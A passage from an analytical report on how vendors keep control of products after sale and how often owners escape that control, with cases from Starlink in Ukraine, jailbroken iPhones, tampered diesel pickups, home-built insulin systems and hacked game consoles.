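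Ukraine and SpaceX responded with two measures. By 31 January SpaceX was disconnecting terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres per hour, which made them much less useful on drones. In early February it also began to block every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a whitelist that the Ukrainian government compiles. Soldiers register through a military system, and civilians can register at post offices and public service centres.

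In Myanmar, SpaceX first had to find the terminals it wanted to block, and it left the rest working. In Ukraine it uses a whitelist, which blocks every terminal unless someone has vouched for it. This catches users whom the vendor could never have identified, but it also cuts off legitimate users who fail to register. That risk was serious because only half of the about 200,000 terminals in the country had come through official channels. Most Ukrainian users seem to have registered in time, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw.

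The immediate effect on Russian forces is harder to measure than the early reports suggested. Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* reported that traffic fell sharply on 4 February, but a 75% drop in traffic does not mean that Russia had been using 75% of the terminals. Ukrainian officials had told Reuters that Russia used thousands of terminals, which would be a small part of 200,000. Russian terminals may have carried unusually heavy traffic, such as drone video, or many Ukrainian terminals may have gone offline as well.

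The Insider reported 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the week after the shutdown was close to normal and 1 February was unusually high. Ukraine also began its most successful offensive since 2023, which NATO officials linked to the shutdown. The Insider cautioned that Ukrainian troop movements may have contributed too.

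The clearest effect was on drones. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, had regularly published videos of Starlink-guided drones hitting targets far behind the front. From the start of February it published none, at least until The Insider's report appeared. A drone needs a light, fast connection that works on the move, and Russia had no ready substitute.

A command post has more options. Russian troops went back to radios, field telephones and fibre-optic cable, and by 9 February they were receiving large numbers of dishes for Russia's own satellites. Soldiers complained that the dishes were bulky, slow, expensive and easy for the enemy to spot. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems". The Russians would need up to six months to rebuild their command arrangements,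 according to Ukrainian estimates. Withdrawing a live service can therefore cause damage for months even when the user finds a replacement, because the replacement may be worse.

Russia also tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals for it. In February, Ukraine's security service detained a couple it said had agreed to do this for $30 a terminal. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026) lists several later cases, including a network in Kyiv that allegedly used fake passports and an unwitting postal worker to activate 76 terminals. In the largest, the security service accuses a man in Dnipro of registering more than 1,000 terminals through people who lent their names. According to The Insider, Ukrainian officials also said that people in Russia were blackmailing the families of prisoners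 of war into registering terminals.

A thousand terminals is only about 0.5% of those in Ukraine, but it is a large number compared with the thousands that Russia had used. Nasha Niva reported that the defence minister had promised to make registration "as simple as possible", and a simple procedure is also easy for people paid to give false information. Stricter identity checks might have stopped some false registrations, but they would also have kept more Ukrainians offline during a war. Khimich argues that a service freely available to large numbers of civilians cannot reliably keep out people who would use it as a weapon.

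A falsely registered terminal is still under SpaceX's control because it depends on the company's satellites. The SSU said that it had blocked all the terminals the Dnipro suspect had registered. Users who deceive the provider of a live service have to keep deceiving it, whereas removing the lock from a stolen harvester may end the manufacturer's control permanently. Ukrainian hackers exploited this dependence by posing online as people who could reactivate Russian terminals. They reported learning the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals and collecting almost $6,000 in fees from Russian soldiers.

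This dependence also gave SpaceX power over Ukraine. On 14 October 2026 the company restricted the Ukrainian military's accounts without warning, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). These accounts had been exempt from the speed limit, but drones began to lose their connection at speeds as low as 72 kilometres per hour. SpaceX raised the threshold to 160 the next day, but service had not fully recovered by 16 October. Two American officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). The restrictions came amid tension over Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries.

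This is close to Zittrain's fear that governments would use the tether. EchoStar could contest the order against it in court, but Ukraine's army lost part of its service overnight, without a hearing. The same system had disconnected its enemy eight months earlier.

### When the maker leaves

A tether can also fail because the vendor no longer wants to supply the service or can't afford to. The Revolv hub cost $300 and let people control lights, garage doors and sensors from a phone. Perzanowski and Schultz recount in *The Internet of Hackable Things You Don't Own* that it came with a "lifetime subscription" to updates and new features. Nest, which Google owned, bought Revolv in 2014 and announced in April 2016 that the hub would stop working in mid-May.

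Nest offered refunds, but these would not restore the home systems that owners had built to rely on the hub. One customer, quoted by Tusikov, expected to lose motion-activated security lights and a homemade system for deterring burglars during holidays. The shutdown was not a response to any danger in the product, and it left this customer less protected.

Accounts differ on how Nest disabled the hub. Perzanowski and Schultz mention a final software update, while Tusikov describes Nest withdrawing the services the hub needed. The difference would matter to an owner who wanted to keep the hub working, because taking it offline could block an update but not replace a missing service. A hub does not inherently need a distant server to turn on a lamp when a sensor detects movement, so it can be designed to keep doing this after its maker has gone.

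Moxie, a companion robot for children, depended more heavily on its maker, Embodied, because the company's servers supplied what it said to children. When Embodied ran short of money in late 2024, it announced that it was closing and that Moxie would stop working. Families faced losing a robot their children had come to treat as a friend, though nothing was wrong with it. To keep it working, an owner would have needed control of its software and another source for its conversation.

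A vendor that plans ahead before ending its service can reduce the loss to owners by removing the activation check in a final update, or by publishing the server software so that owners can run the service themselves. Either way, the vendor permanently gives up control of the product, including the power to stop it if someone later finds a danger in it.

If the vendor does nothing, what happens next depends on the form of control. Products that have passed a one-time check keep working, but owners may not be able to set them up again after erasing them. Products with a repeated check stop when their licences expire, and products that need a live service stop as soon as the servers do. Users of the abandoned home-control app, by contrast, could keep running it, but nobody was there to repair it. Users of a live service avoid the risk of running unrepaired software, but they lose the product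 even if it was safe.

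## How many users have escaped

Russian soldiers, scammers in Myanmar and some American farmers all found ways around a vendor's control, but a few striking cases don't show what most owners do. To know that, we need the escape rate, which is the number of escaped products in use divided by the total number of products in use.

Both numbers are hard to obtain. Owners who escape rarely announce it, and vendors usually publish how many products they have sold, which is larger than the number still in use. Most published rates therefore use a substitute for one or both numbers, and the choice of substitute can change the rate greatly.

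### Why published rates disagree

Many estimates divide by products sold. People lose, break and replace their devices, so this makes the rate too low. If the count of escaped products is right, the correction is simple:

true rate = published rate ÷ share of products sold that are still in use

If half the products sold are no longer in use, a published escape rate of 4% of products sold becomes 8% of those still in use. Counts of altered AI models have a similar weakness, because a download, like a sale, does not prove that anyone is using the product.

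Some estimates count escapes, while others count products currently outside the vendor's control. Suppose 10 of every 100 owners alter a product during its first year, and 6 of them later install an update that undoes the change. Counting alterations gives 10%, but counting products still altered at the end of the year gives 4%. The count of alterations can never fall, and it may include the same device several times if its owner alters it again after each update.

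The count also depends on the period it covers. A program that counts devices when they connect will record more of them in a month than in a day, because some connect only occasionally.

Finally, counts usually cover only some owners. An app store for altered phones counts its own visitors, and a security company counts the phones that have its software installed. Both may also prefer a high number, because it helps the store attract developers and helps the security company sell protection.

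### Jailbroken iPhones

Jailbreaking means altering the software of an iPhone, iPad or iPod touch to remove Apple's restrictions, usually so that it can run apps Apple has not approved. Apple no longer decides what the device runs, though the device may still rely on Apple's servers. A jailbreak typically installed Cydia, an alternative app store founded by Jay Freeman, so Cydia's records are a good guide to how many people had jailbroken their devices.

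In early 2013 Cydia had about 23 million monthly users. Business Insider's *The Latest Jailbreak Statistics Are Jaw-Dropping* compared this with the 500 million devices Apple had sold and concluded that slightly fewer than 5% were outside Apple's control. The ratio is 4.6%, which understates the share because many of those 500 million devices were no longer in use.

Apple (2013) reported in a press release that nearly 300 million devices were running iOS 6 in late January, five months after it came out. At least that many devices were in use, so Cydia's 23 million users were at most about 7.7% of the total. This puts the true share between 4.6% and 7.7%.

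MacTrast reported that 80% of devices might be running iOS 6, based on developers' statistics. That would mean 375 million devices in use and a rate of 6.1%. MacTrast also described all 500 million devices as in use, which is the mistake that produces the lower figure.

The range covers only devices that opened Cydia during the month. Some jailbroken devices did not, so the full rate may have been higher. Freeman found jailbroken devices difficult to count, according to Cult of Mac's *Cydia Paid $8 Million To Jailbreak Devs Last Year* (2012). He cited a 2010 study by the analytics company Flurry that put the share of devices running Cydia at 6% to 12%. Pingdom's *Where jailbreaking iPhones is most common* gives another of his estimates, up to 8.5% of iPhones and iPod touches. These figures are broadly compatible with the 2013 range but too imprecise to show whether the rate had fallen.

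Cydia's own figures also varied with the period they covered. Freeman said in 2012 that an average of 1.5 million people opened the store each day. iClarified's *Number of Devices Running Cydia in Past Two Months* (2013) reported in January that he had counted 22,780,029 devices over two months. In March he gave a figure of 23 million, then pointed out that people were repeating it without saying that it covered only the last month. The March count had reached about the same total in half the time, so comparing the two figures directly would understate the growth in jailbreaking.

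Between those two counts, hackers released Evasi0n, a tool for jailbreaking devices with iOS 6. The wait for a jailbreak had grown with each new iPhone, from 14 days for the 3GS to 38 for the 4, 98 for the 4S and 136 for the 5. Within four days, people had used Evasi0n on nearly 7 million devices, including 5.15 million iPhones and 1.35 million iPads, according to iClarified's *Evasi0n Jailbreaks Nearly 7 Million Devices in 4 Days* (2013). An earlier tool, released in 2011, had reached only 1.4 million devices in nine days.

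By 2 March, Cydia had recorded 14,051,500 devices running iOS 6, according to iClarified's *Over 14 Million Unique Devices Have Now Been Jailbroken With Evasi0n* (2013). About half of these had appeared within four days of the tool's release. Many owners had evidently been waiting for a way to jailbreak their devices, so the iPhone 5's escape rate of close to zero in January did not show that its owners were content with Apple's restrictions.

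Adding the 7 million to the 23 million would probably count many people twice. Cydia already had almost 23 million users before Evasi0n appeared, so many of Evasi0n's early users had probably jailbroken an earlier version of iOS and were doing so again after an update.

Cydia's records also suggest that users who refused updates were more likely to jailbreak. About 9 million of its 23 million monthly users were on versions older than iOS 6. If MacTrast's estimate of 80% is right, only about 75 million devices still ran those versions, and about 12% of them were jailbroken, compared with less than 5% of devices on iOS 6. Owners of jailbroken devices had a reason not to update, because an update usually removes a jailbreak, but they would also have missed Apple's security fixes. The difference between the two rates depends heavily on the 80% figure. If all 500 million devices had still been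 in use, the rates would have been almost equal.

### Much lower figures in 2017

Four years later, the published rates were far lower. Skycure, a mobile-security company that became part of Symantec, counted how many of the phones and tablets it monitored had been altered by their owners or by malware. Symantec's *Q1 2017 Mobile Threat Intelligence Report* (2017) gives a rate of 0.01% for Apple devices managed by a company and 0.32% for those that people managed themselves. The higher rate is about a fourteenth of the lowest estimate for 2013.

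The two years' figures describe different groups of people, so the real decline may have been smaller. Cydia counted its visitors everywhere, while Symantec saw only devices with its security software. People who install such software are probably less likely to remove their phone's built-in protections. Many companies also ban jailbroken phones, which gives employees who have one good reason to keep it off the company's system, and Symantec would not see those phones.

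Symantec warned that advanced jailbreaks were becoming very hard to detect, which would make its figures too low. But malware can jailbreak a phone without the owner's knowledge, and counting such phones as escapes would make the rate too high. Symantec based its figures on "millions of monthly security tests" but did not say how many devices it had tested, so readers cannot tell how much chance affected a rate as small as one in ten thousand.

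The same company's figures from a year earlier provide better evidence of a decline. Skycure's *Mobile Threat Intelligence Report, Q1 2016* (2016) put the jailbreaking rate at 0.56% for self-managed Apple devices, so the rate fell by more than two-fifths over the following year. "Rooting", the equivalent alteration of an Android device, fell from 3.85% to 1.54% among self-managed devices and from 0.71% to 0.13% among company-managed ones. Changes in Skycure's customers could explain part of this, but a security company has little reason to exaggerate a decline in a danger it sells protection against. Symantec thought owners had less need to alter their devices because Apple and Google were allowing more customisation.

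These figures are almost ten years old, too old to treat as current, but they show how much the escape rate depends on the type of escape. Symantec found that 91% of active Apple devices were running the latest major version of iOS, so about 9% were not, which is more than 25 times the rate of jailbreaking on self-managed devices. Some of those devices were probably too old to run the new version, but the owners of the rest had put off or refused the update.

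### Diesel pickups without pollution controls

Removing the pollution controls from a diesel truck harms other people, whereas jailbreaking a phone mainly puts its owner at risk. Manufacturers fit filters, catalysts and engine software to limit soot and nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. Some owners have these controls removed and the engine software altered so the truck still runs normally. They may want more power, better fuel economy or lower maintenance costs. The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, prohibits removing the controls and selling products for doing so, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls aftermarket defeat devices.

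EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates how many owners had tampered with their emission controls. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) says this was apparently the first attempt in any country to measure the scale of such tampering. The estimate covers only large pickups, between 8,500 and 14,000 pounds, whose controls had been completely removed or disabled.

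Its investigators could not inspect the trucks, so they counted sales of the software that makes removal possible. They used records from 26 companies, obtained during about five years of enforcement work. They assumed each copy sold meant one altered truck, because manufacturers generally restrict a copy to a single vehicle.

The investigators identified 57 product lines. They had the manufacturers' own sales figures for 18 and distributors' figures for 27, and they left out the other 12 because they had no figures for them. Since a distributor makes only some of a product's sales, they assumed its share was 25%, 50% or 75% of the total, depending on how many other sellers they could find. For example, if a distributor had sold 600 copies and they assumed a share of 50%, they counted 1,200 altered trucks.

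The sales records alone accounted for 352,109 trucks altered from 2009 to 2019, and adjusting for missing sales raised the total to 557,478. EPA calculated that these totals were 9% and 15% of the 3.8 million such trucks registered in 2016 that dated from 2003 or later. It left out older trucks because they probably never had these controls. News reports usually repeat the larger total, although more than a third of it comes from assumptions about missing sales.

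The agency warned that neither figure was an estimate of how common tampering was nationally. Both leave out sellers it had not investigated and trucks whose controls were only partly disabled, so they may be too low. But they also compare eleven years of sales with the trucks registered in a single year. By the end of 2019, some of the altered trucks had probably been scrapped, and others were too new to have been registered in 2016. This would make the percentages too high, and the sales records don't show which error is larger.

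Even so, the lower figure of 9% is above the highest estimate for Cydia's users in 2013. The adjusted rate exceeded 24% in Idaho and North Dakota. About half of the trucks were no more than three years old when their owners altered them, so worn-out parts probably don't explain all of the alterations.

To estimate the extra pollution, EPA used this calculation for each group of trucks:

extra pollution = altered trucks × miles left to drive × (emissions per mile after alteration − emissions per mile before)

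In tests, trucks without their controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxides and 15 to 40 times as much soot. Where the agency had no test results, it used the official emission levels of older engines, which gave a smaller increase. It estimated that the 557,478 trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and more than 5,000 tons of soot over the rest of their lives. The recorded sales alone accounted for about 348,000 tons of the nitrogen oxides and 3,500 tons of the soot.

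The agency compared the extra nitrogen oxides to the effect of adding more than 9 million unaltered pickups to the roads. Most of that effect came from the 204,066 newest trucks, which had the most advanced controls. Altering them was like adding 6.9 million trucks, or about 34 for each one altered. Altering the 72,904 oldest trucks was like adding only 21,016, or about 0.3 each, because they had polluted much more before they were altered. The same escape rate can therefore cause far more harm when the control is more effective.

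### The retreat from enforcement

The agency made defeat devices a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* lists 172 civil cases completed in those years, with penalties of $55.5 million, and 17 criminal cases that led to a combined 54 months in prison. Federal investigators concentrated on manufacturers and sellers, and largely left discouraging owners to the states. This made sense because the products of only 28 companies accounted for every truck in the 2020 estimate.

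In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling pollution controls. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no new ones. The order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and more than 20 investigations, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The department had adopted a defence argument that tampering with a truck's diagnostic software is only a civil offence. The environmental agency's career lawyers disagreed, but its head of enforcement also ended its criminal investigations.

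On 3 July Trump pardoned nine more people, whose cases ranged from about a dozen vehicles to hundreds of thousands. The largest involved Aaron Rudolf of North Carolina, whom the government had linked to more than 250,000 defeat devices (Guillén, 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*). In December he pardoned another nine people and a Louisiana company whose owner said it had tuned more than 175,000 vehicles (Lockridge, 2026, *Trump Issues More Diesel Emissions Pardons*). Those two businesses may have served vehicles that the 2020 estimate excludes, so their totals are not shares of it, but they show how a few suppliers can enable a very large number of escapes.

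Guillén also cites a 2024 government estimate that Rudolf's devices caused as much pollution as 11 million extra vehicles would, which is more than the 2020 figure for all sellers combined. Such comparisons evidently depend heavily on which vehicles are counted, so the tonnages are a safer guide to the damage.

Tampering remains illegal, and *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (National Law Review, 2026) warned companies that they still risk heavy civil penalties. Many of the convicted mechanics said they had been helping people who could not afford repairs. Health groups expect more pollution. In *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026), Laura Kate Bender of the American Lung Association said that emission standards "are only as good as their enforcement". Will Humble of the Arizona Public Health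 Association expected little lasting harm if the next president resumed enforcement, because the rules had not changed.

It is too early to know which of them is right. The 2020 estimate covers sales only up to 2019, so it cannot show how much the enforcement campaign reduced tampering or whether the retreat has increased it.

The government may also relax one of the controls. Many diesel trucks need a special fluid to remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust, and they automatically cut engine power if it runs out. In July 2026 the agency proposed ending these power cuts (Wolfe 2026, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*). The proposal was still not final in mid-November (Clark 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*). If it takes effect, drivers will have one less reason to alter their trucks, so the escape rate could fall without any reduction in pollution.

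### Comparing the rates

The Autopilot recall provides an escape rate for a restriction whose only purpose is safety, and some drivers would no doubt have preferred the old software. At the end of 2025, 1.2% of recalled cars still lacked the update. Deliberate refusals account for at most that share, because some of those cars had probably been scrapped or had stayed offline. The figure excludes drivers who accepted the update and then found a way to defeat the monitoring, because their cars count as repaired.

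The rates in the table below run from 0.01% to 15%, but some of that spread comes from differences in how users were counted. The iPhone figures for 2013 and 2017 also cover different groups of people. The diesel figure accumulates over eleven years, while the others describe a month, a quarter or a single date. The comparison between company-managed and self-managed devices is more reliable because the same company counted both in the same months. Even there, company bans may have kept some altered phones out of the count.

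| Product | Control | What the user gains | Escape rate | Year | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones, iPads and iPod touches | Apple's limits on software | Unapproved apps and customisation | 4.6% to 7.7% | 2013 | Fair: the app store's own count, with an estimated number of devices in use |
| Apple devices, self-managed | Apple's limits on software | Unapproved apps and customisation | 0.32% | Early 2017 | Weak: a security company's users, number unknown |
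| Apple devices, company-managed | Apple's limits and the employer's rules | Unapproved apps and customisation | 0.01% | Early 2017 | Weak: the same source, and bans may hide some devices |
| Android devices, self-managed | Limits on access to system software | More control over the device | 1.54% | Early 2017 | Weak: the same source |
| Android devices, company-managed | Limits on system access and the employer's rules | More control over the device | 0.13% | Early 2017 | Weak: the same source, and bans may hide some devices |
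| Large diesel pickups, 2003 or later | Pollution controls | Power, fuel economy and cheaper maintenance | 9% from recorded sales, 15% with the adjustment | 2009–2019 | Fair for sales, weaker for trucks in use |
| Tesla cars in the Autopilot recall | Closer monitoring of the driver | Fewer demands for attention | At most 1.2%, for refusing the update only | End of 2025 | Good for installations, but Tesla's own count and silent on motives |

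## Why users escape, and what makes it easy or hard

Users escape some controls far more often than others. Much of the difference depends on what users gain by escaping, whether an expert can make the method easy for others to use, what users lose by leaving, whether the vendor offers a permitted way to do the same thing, and what the law allows. Each explains some cases well and others badly.

### What the user gains

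Some people with type 1 diabetes went looking for certain old Medtronic insulin pumps because the pumps had a security flaw. Their bodies cannot make insulin, which controls blood sugar, and very high or very low blood sugar can kill. By 2014 a patient could buy a pump and a sensor that measured blood sugar continuously, but could not connect the two. A few hackers realised that the flaw would let a small computer adjust the dose automatically, and they published free software for this in 2015.

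Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019) describes Doug Boss, a Texan who met a stranger in a police-station car park to buy discontinued pumps, though he already had a new one under warranty. He had not slept well for ten years because an alarm woke him whenever his blood sugar went too high or too low, and the automated system let him sleep. Buyers like him learned to avoid pumps whose software included the security fix.

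In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against home-built insulin-delivery systems after one user had an accidental, non-fatal overdose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019). The next month Medtronic recalled some of its MiniMed insulin pumps. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that a stranger nearby could connect to a pump wirelessly and deliver too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not update the pumps, so it offered replacements to an estimated 4,000 American patients. The FDA knew of no one harmed by such an attack.

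The regulator and the patients were weighing different dangers. Boss, who works in IT, thought the risk of an attack was remote compared with the everyday risk of forgetting to log a cup of coffee on his phone. Later evidence has mostly favoured the patients. *Why #WeAreNotWaiting* (Braune, Gajewska and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 897 users and parents of users in 35 countries. On average, they reported that blood sugar had been in the healthy range 63% of the time before they automated dosing and 80% afterwards. The survey relied on volunteers from user groups, and people who had stopped using the systems or been harmed were less likely to answer. But the review *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) reports that a randomised trial also found the approach safe and effective.

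The recall may still have been justified. About 83% of the adults in the survey had a university degree, and about a quarter of all respondents had a professional background in IT. Patients who wore the same pump without automating it faced the full security risk without the benefit of automation.

Some users suspected that Medtronic's real aim in the recall was to stop them from using its pumps in home-built systems, but the recall did not end the practice. Sophos, a security company, observed that Medtronic could get pumps back from clinics but could not take them from people already using them this way. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, still lists several of the recalled models as compatible with home-built systems.

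Few of the millions of people with type 1 diabetes escaped vendor control, even though they had a lot to gain. At least 3,262 people had reported using home-built systems by March 2024, according to *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, and *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact* cites an estimate of more than 10,000. Most people with the disease would like to sleep through the night, but compatible pumps were scarce and the system took work to set up.

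### When the vendor supplies the motive

Medtronic's customers wanted something the pump had never done, but users also try to escape when a vendor takes away something the product already did. In September 2016, some HP office printers stopped accepting other companies' ink because of a feature HP called "dynamic security". Fortune (2016) reported that, after protests, HP admitted it should have explained the feature better and promised an optional update to remove it. In November 2020, HP released another update that switched the feature on, or back on, in some models.

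HP says its ink-blocking feature reduces counterfeiting and improves security. TechSpot's *HP settles lawsuit over ink-blocking printer update* gives the common view that HP wants to sell more ink because it makes little money on printers. HP settled a lawsuit over the 2020 update without admitting wrongdoing or compensating customers in general. According to PC Gamer's *HP settles the class action lawsuit*, it paid $5,000 to each of three named plaintiffs and let owners of certain models decline the feature.

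HP printer owners who use other companies' cheaper cartridges now have a good reason to refuse every HP update, even one that fixes a security flaw, because it might block those cartridges. Nobody knows how many owners have done so. Security could suffer even after the dispute ends, because people who have lost a function to one update may distrust the next, even from another company.

In 2022 the Polish operator Lower Silesian Railways had an independent workshop, SPS, service some of its trains instead of their manufacturer, Newag. Several of the trains would not start. According to RailTarget, more than half of these trains were out of service, so the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements, and SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty a day. SPS hired the hacking group Dragon Sector, which got the trains running and announced that it had found an undocumented locking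 code in their software.

Newag denies that it blocked the trains deliberately. It told the railway that a "safety system" had stopped them, but RailTarget reported that 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* reports that Newag has sued SPS and Dragon Sector for €1.37 million, alleging defamation and copyright infringement. Poland's competition authority and prosecutors have also taken up the case. If Dragon Sector is right, Newag's lock gave SPS, a workshop with no interest in hacking, a strong financial reason to hire hackers.

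### Whether an expert can package the method

Few owners could defeat a lock themselves, so the escape rate depends heavily on whether an expert can turn a discovery into a tool that anyone can use. Experts did this with Evasi0n for iPhones and with the software for altering diesel pickups.

Microsoft's Xbox One shows that few users escape when a hack is too hard for most of them to use. The console went on sale in 2013, and nobody publicly broke its main protections for more than 12 years, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived, Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026). In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a method at a conference. Microsoft cannot repair the flaw with an update. But the method works only on the original model and is too complex for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally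 been hacked* (2026), so almost every owner is still restricted by the protections.

Even a well-packaged tool may attract few users. A team of hackers gave owners of Nintendo's Wii a free program, the Homebrew Channel, for running "homebrew", hobbyists' software that the vendor has not approved. The team reported one million users among 73 million consoles sold, or about 1.4%, in its conference talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (fail0verflow, 2010). Nintendo had released nine updates in three years, and by the team's account eight offered nothing that an owner would want. The count of users leaves out people who fitted chips to play pirated games, so the Wii's full escape rate was higher. But most owners had bought a Wii to play Nintendo's games, which they could already do.

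The insulin pumps are an exception in the other direction, because thousands of users escaped even though it was hard. They had to find a discontinued pump, buy other equipment and follow detailed instructions. Volunteers made up for the difficult setup by helping new users. One mother spent two hours on the phone with a creator of the software, and then began answering other people's questions herself.

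### What the user loses by leaving

A vendor can discourage escape without making it more difficult, by denying a service to users who escape. Microsoft banned modified consoles from Xbox Live. HP requires automatic updates for Instant Ink, its ink subscription, though owners of most HP printers may otherwise decline them, according to RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement*.

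As a product ages, users have less to lose by escaping the vendor's control. Many people who automated their insulin were using pumps about ten years old, whose warranties had expired. But they worried about what would happen when the pumps broke. Boss kept spares, and another user studied videos on soldering.

But Boss also had a new pump with a warranty, and he put it aside. The threat of losing something deters only people who value it more than what they would gain by escaping. It therefore works poorly on the most determined users, who may also be the ones able to write tools for everyone else. Sony had this problem with the PlayStation 3.

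### Whether the vendor offers a permitted route

When Sony released the PlayStation 3 in 2006, it included a feature called OtherOS that let owners install Linux, a free operating system, and run their own programs without breaking the console's security. Almost four years passed before anyone fully broke that security, far longer than for rival consoles.

Michael Steil, a programmer who appeared as a guest in the fail0verflow talk, thought OtherOS was the reason. He compared how long various devices had lasted and why hackers had attacked them. The figures below come from the talk and from Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010).

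| Device | Released | Time to first break | Hackers' motive, according to Steil | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Homebrew | Piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Homebrew, use on other phone networks | Piracy |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux | Piracy |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | Piracy |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
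| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew | Piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | Leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years, or 12 months after Sony closed OtherOS | Homebrew, piracy | Piracy |

Steil concluded that hackers will eventually get Linux running on any popular device, so a vendor that permits Linux removes their main reason to attack. Counting from when Sony withdrew Linux support, the PlayStation 3 went unhacked for about as long as the Xbox 360, which had similar security.

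Sony withdrew OtherOS in two steps. In September 2009 it released a slimmer console without the feature. George Hotz, already known for his work on the iPhone, then began studying the PlayStation 3, and in January 2010 he announced a partial break of little practical use. In April Sony issued an update that removed OtherOS from older consoles too, citing "security concerns", as TechRadar's *Sony sued for dropping Linux support on PlayStation 3* reported. Owners who refused the update could keep Linux but lost access to the console's online services.

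In August a company announced a USB device that let the console run homebrew and copied games. Hobbyists soon made other devices do the same thing, so people no longer had to buy the company's. In December fail0verflow showed how to break the console's security much more deeply, and said it was motivated by the removal of OtherOS, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. One of the speakers said that the people who used OtherOS "are the hackers", so Sony had angered the customers who were able to break its security.

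The rival explanation is that hackers wanted to pirate games and talked about Linux because it sounded better. There is decent evidence for this. The first full break was a commercial product, and Steil conceded that piracy seemed to be a key motive for it. Several readers of his article argued that piracy had always been console hackers' goal. One wrote that he had developed a piracy tool and added restrictions to it only as legal cover. Steil also left out a 2006 break of the Xbox 360's disc drive that let people play copied games. Including it would have changed the time and the motive he gave for that console.

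Piracy alone does not explain the timing, though. People had wanted free PlayStation 3 games since 2006, but more than three years passed without a working break. Piracy also does not easily explain why volunteers kept working to restore Linux after August 2010, when anyone who wanted to play copied games could already do so. They defeated much of the remaining security in the process.

The PlayStation 3 also became a more attractive target at the same time, because the slim console was cheaper and sold well. Sony's worry about security was reasonable too, because a permitted route gives skilled people a place to start exploring, even though it also gives them less reason to attack. One reader of Steil's article said that Hotz had used OtherOS to find his partial break. One console is not enough evidence to separate these causes. Most likely, piracy funded the first break, and closing OtherOS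 drew in talented people who had previously left the console alone.

The Xbox One seems to support Steil. Any owner can switch a retail console into Developer Mode and run their own software, but Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* explains that the console cannot play retail games in that mode. Hobbyists therefore get what they want without gaining access to the games Microsoft is protecting. Input's *Microsoft just secretly killed one of Xbox's best features* noted that people had cited this as one reason the console was so resistant to hacking.

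However, Microsoft didn't open Developer Mode to the public until 2016, when the Xbox One had already gone unhacked for more than two years. Its designers had also put unusual effort into security. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) describes a custom chip and software built on the assumption that an attacker could tamper with anything stored outside the chip. Good engineering may be the main reason the console went unhacked for 12 years, with Developer Mode reducing the number of people who wanted to try.

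A permitted route also has to give users what they want. The FDA approved Medtronic's own automated insulin system in 2016, but many users kept their home-built ones, which let them set their own blood-sugar target and choose their own sensor. In the survey by Braune and colleagues, 63.5% of adults said they built their own system partly because commercial ones didn't suit their needs. The FDA later cleared Tidepool Loop, which grew out of the users' software, so some patients can now get this kind of system from a company instead of building it themselves.

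The Chinese drone maker DJI went further and gave up its limit. For years its drones would not take off in certain restricted areas, such as around airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It had made a similar change in Europe the year before. DJI argued that pilots are responsible for where they fly and that regulators now had their own ways to enforce the rules, including a requirement for drones to broadcast their identity. The control no longer has an escape rate because pilots have no block to escape, but that does not show whether the airspace is safer.

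### What the law allows

US copyright law generally forbids breaking a digital lock on copyrighted software, even on a device you own. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. Owners have been allowed to jailbreak their phones since 2010, and later exemptions cover many kinds of repair. Console owners have a much narrower exemption, which lets them get past a lock to repair a disc drive. The exemptions generally cover breaking the lock but not selling tools to do it.

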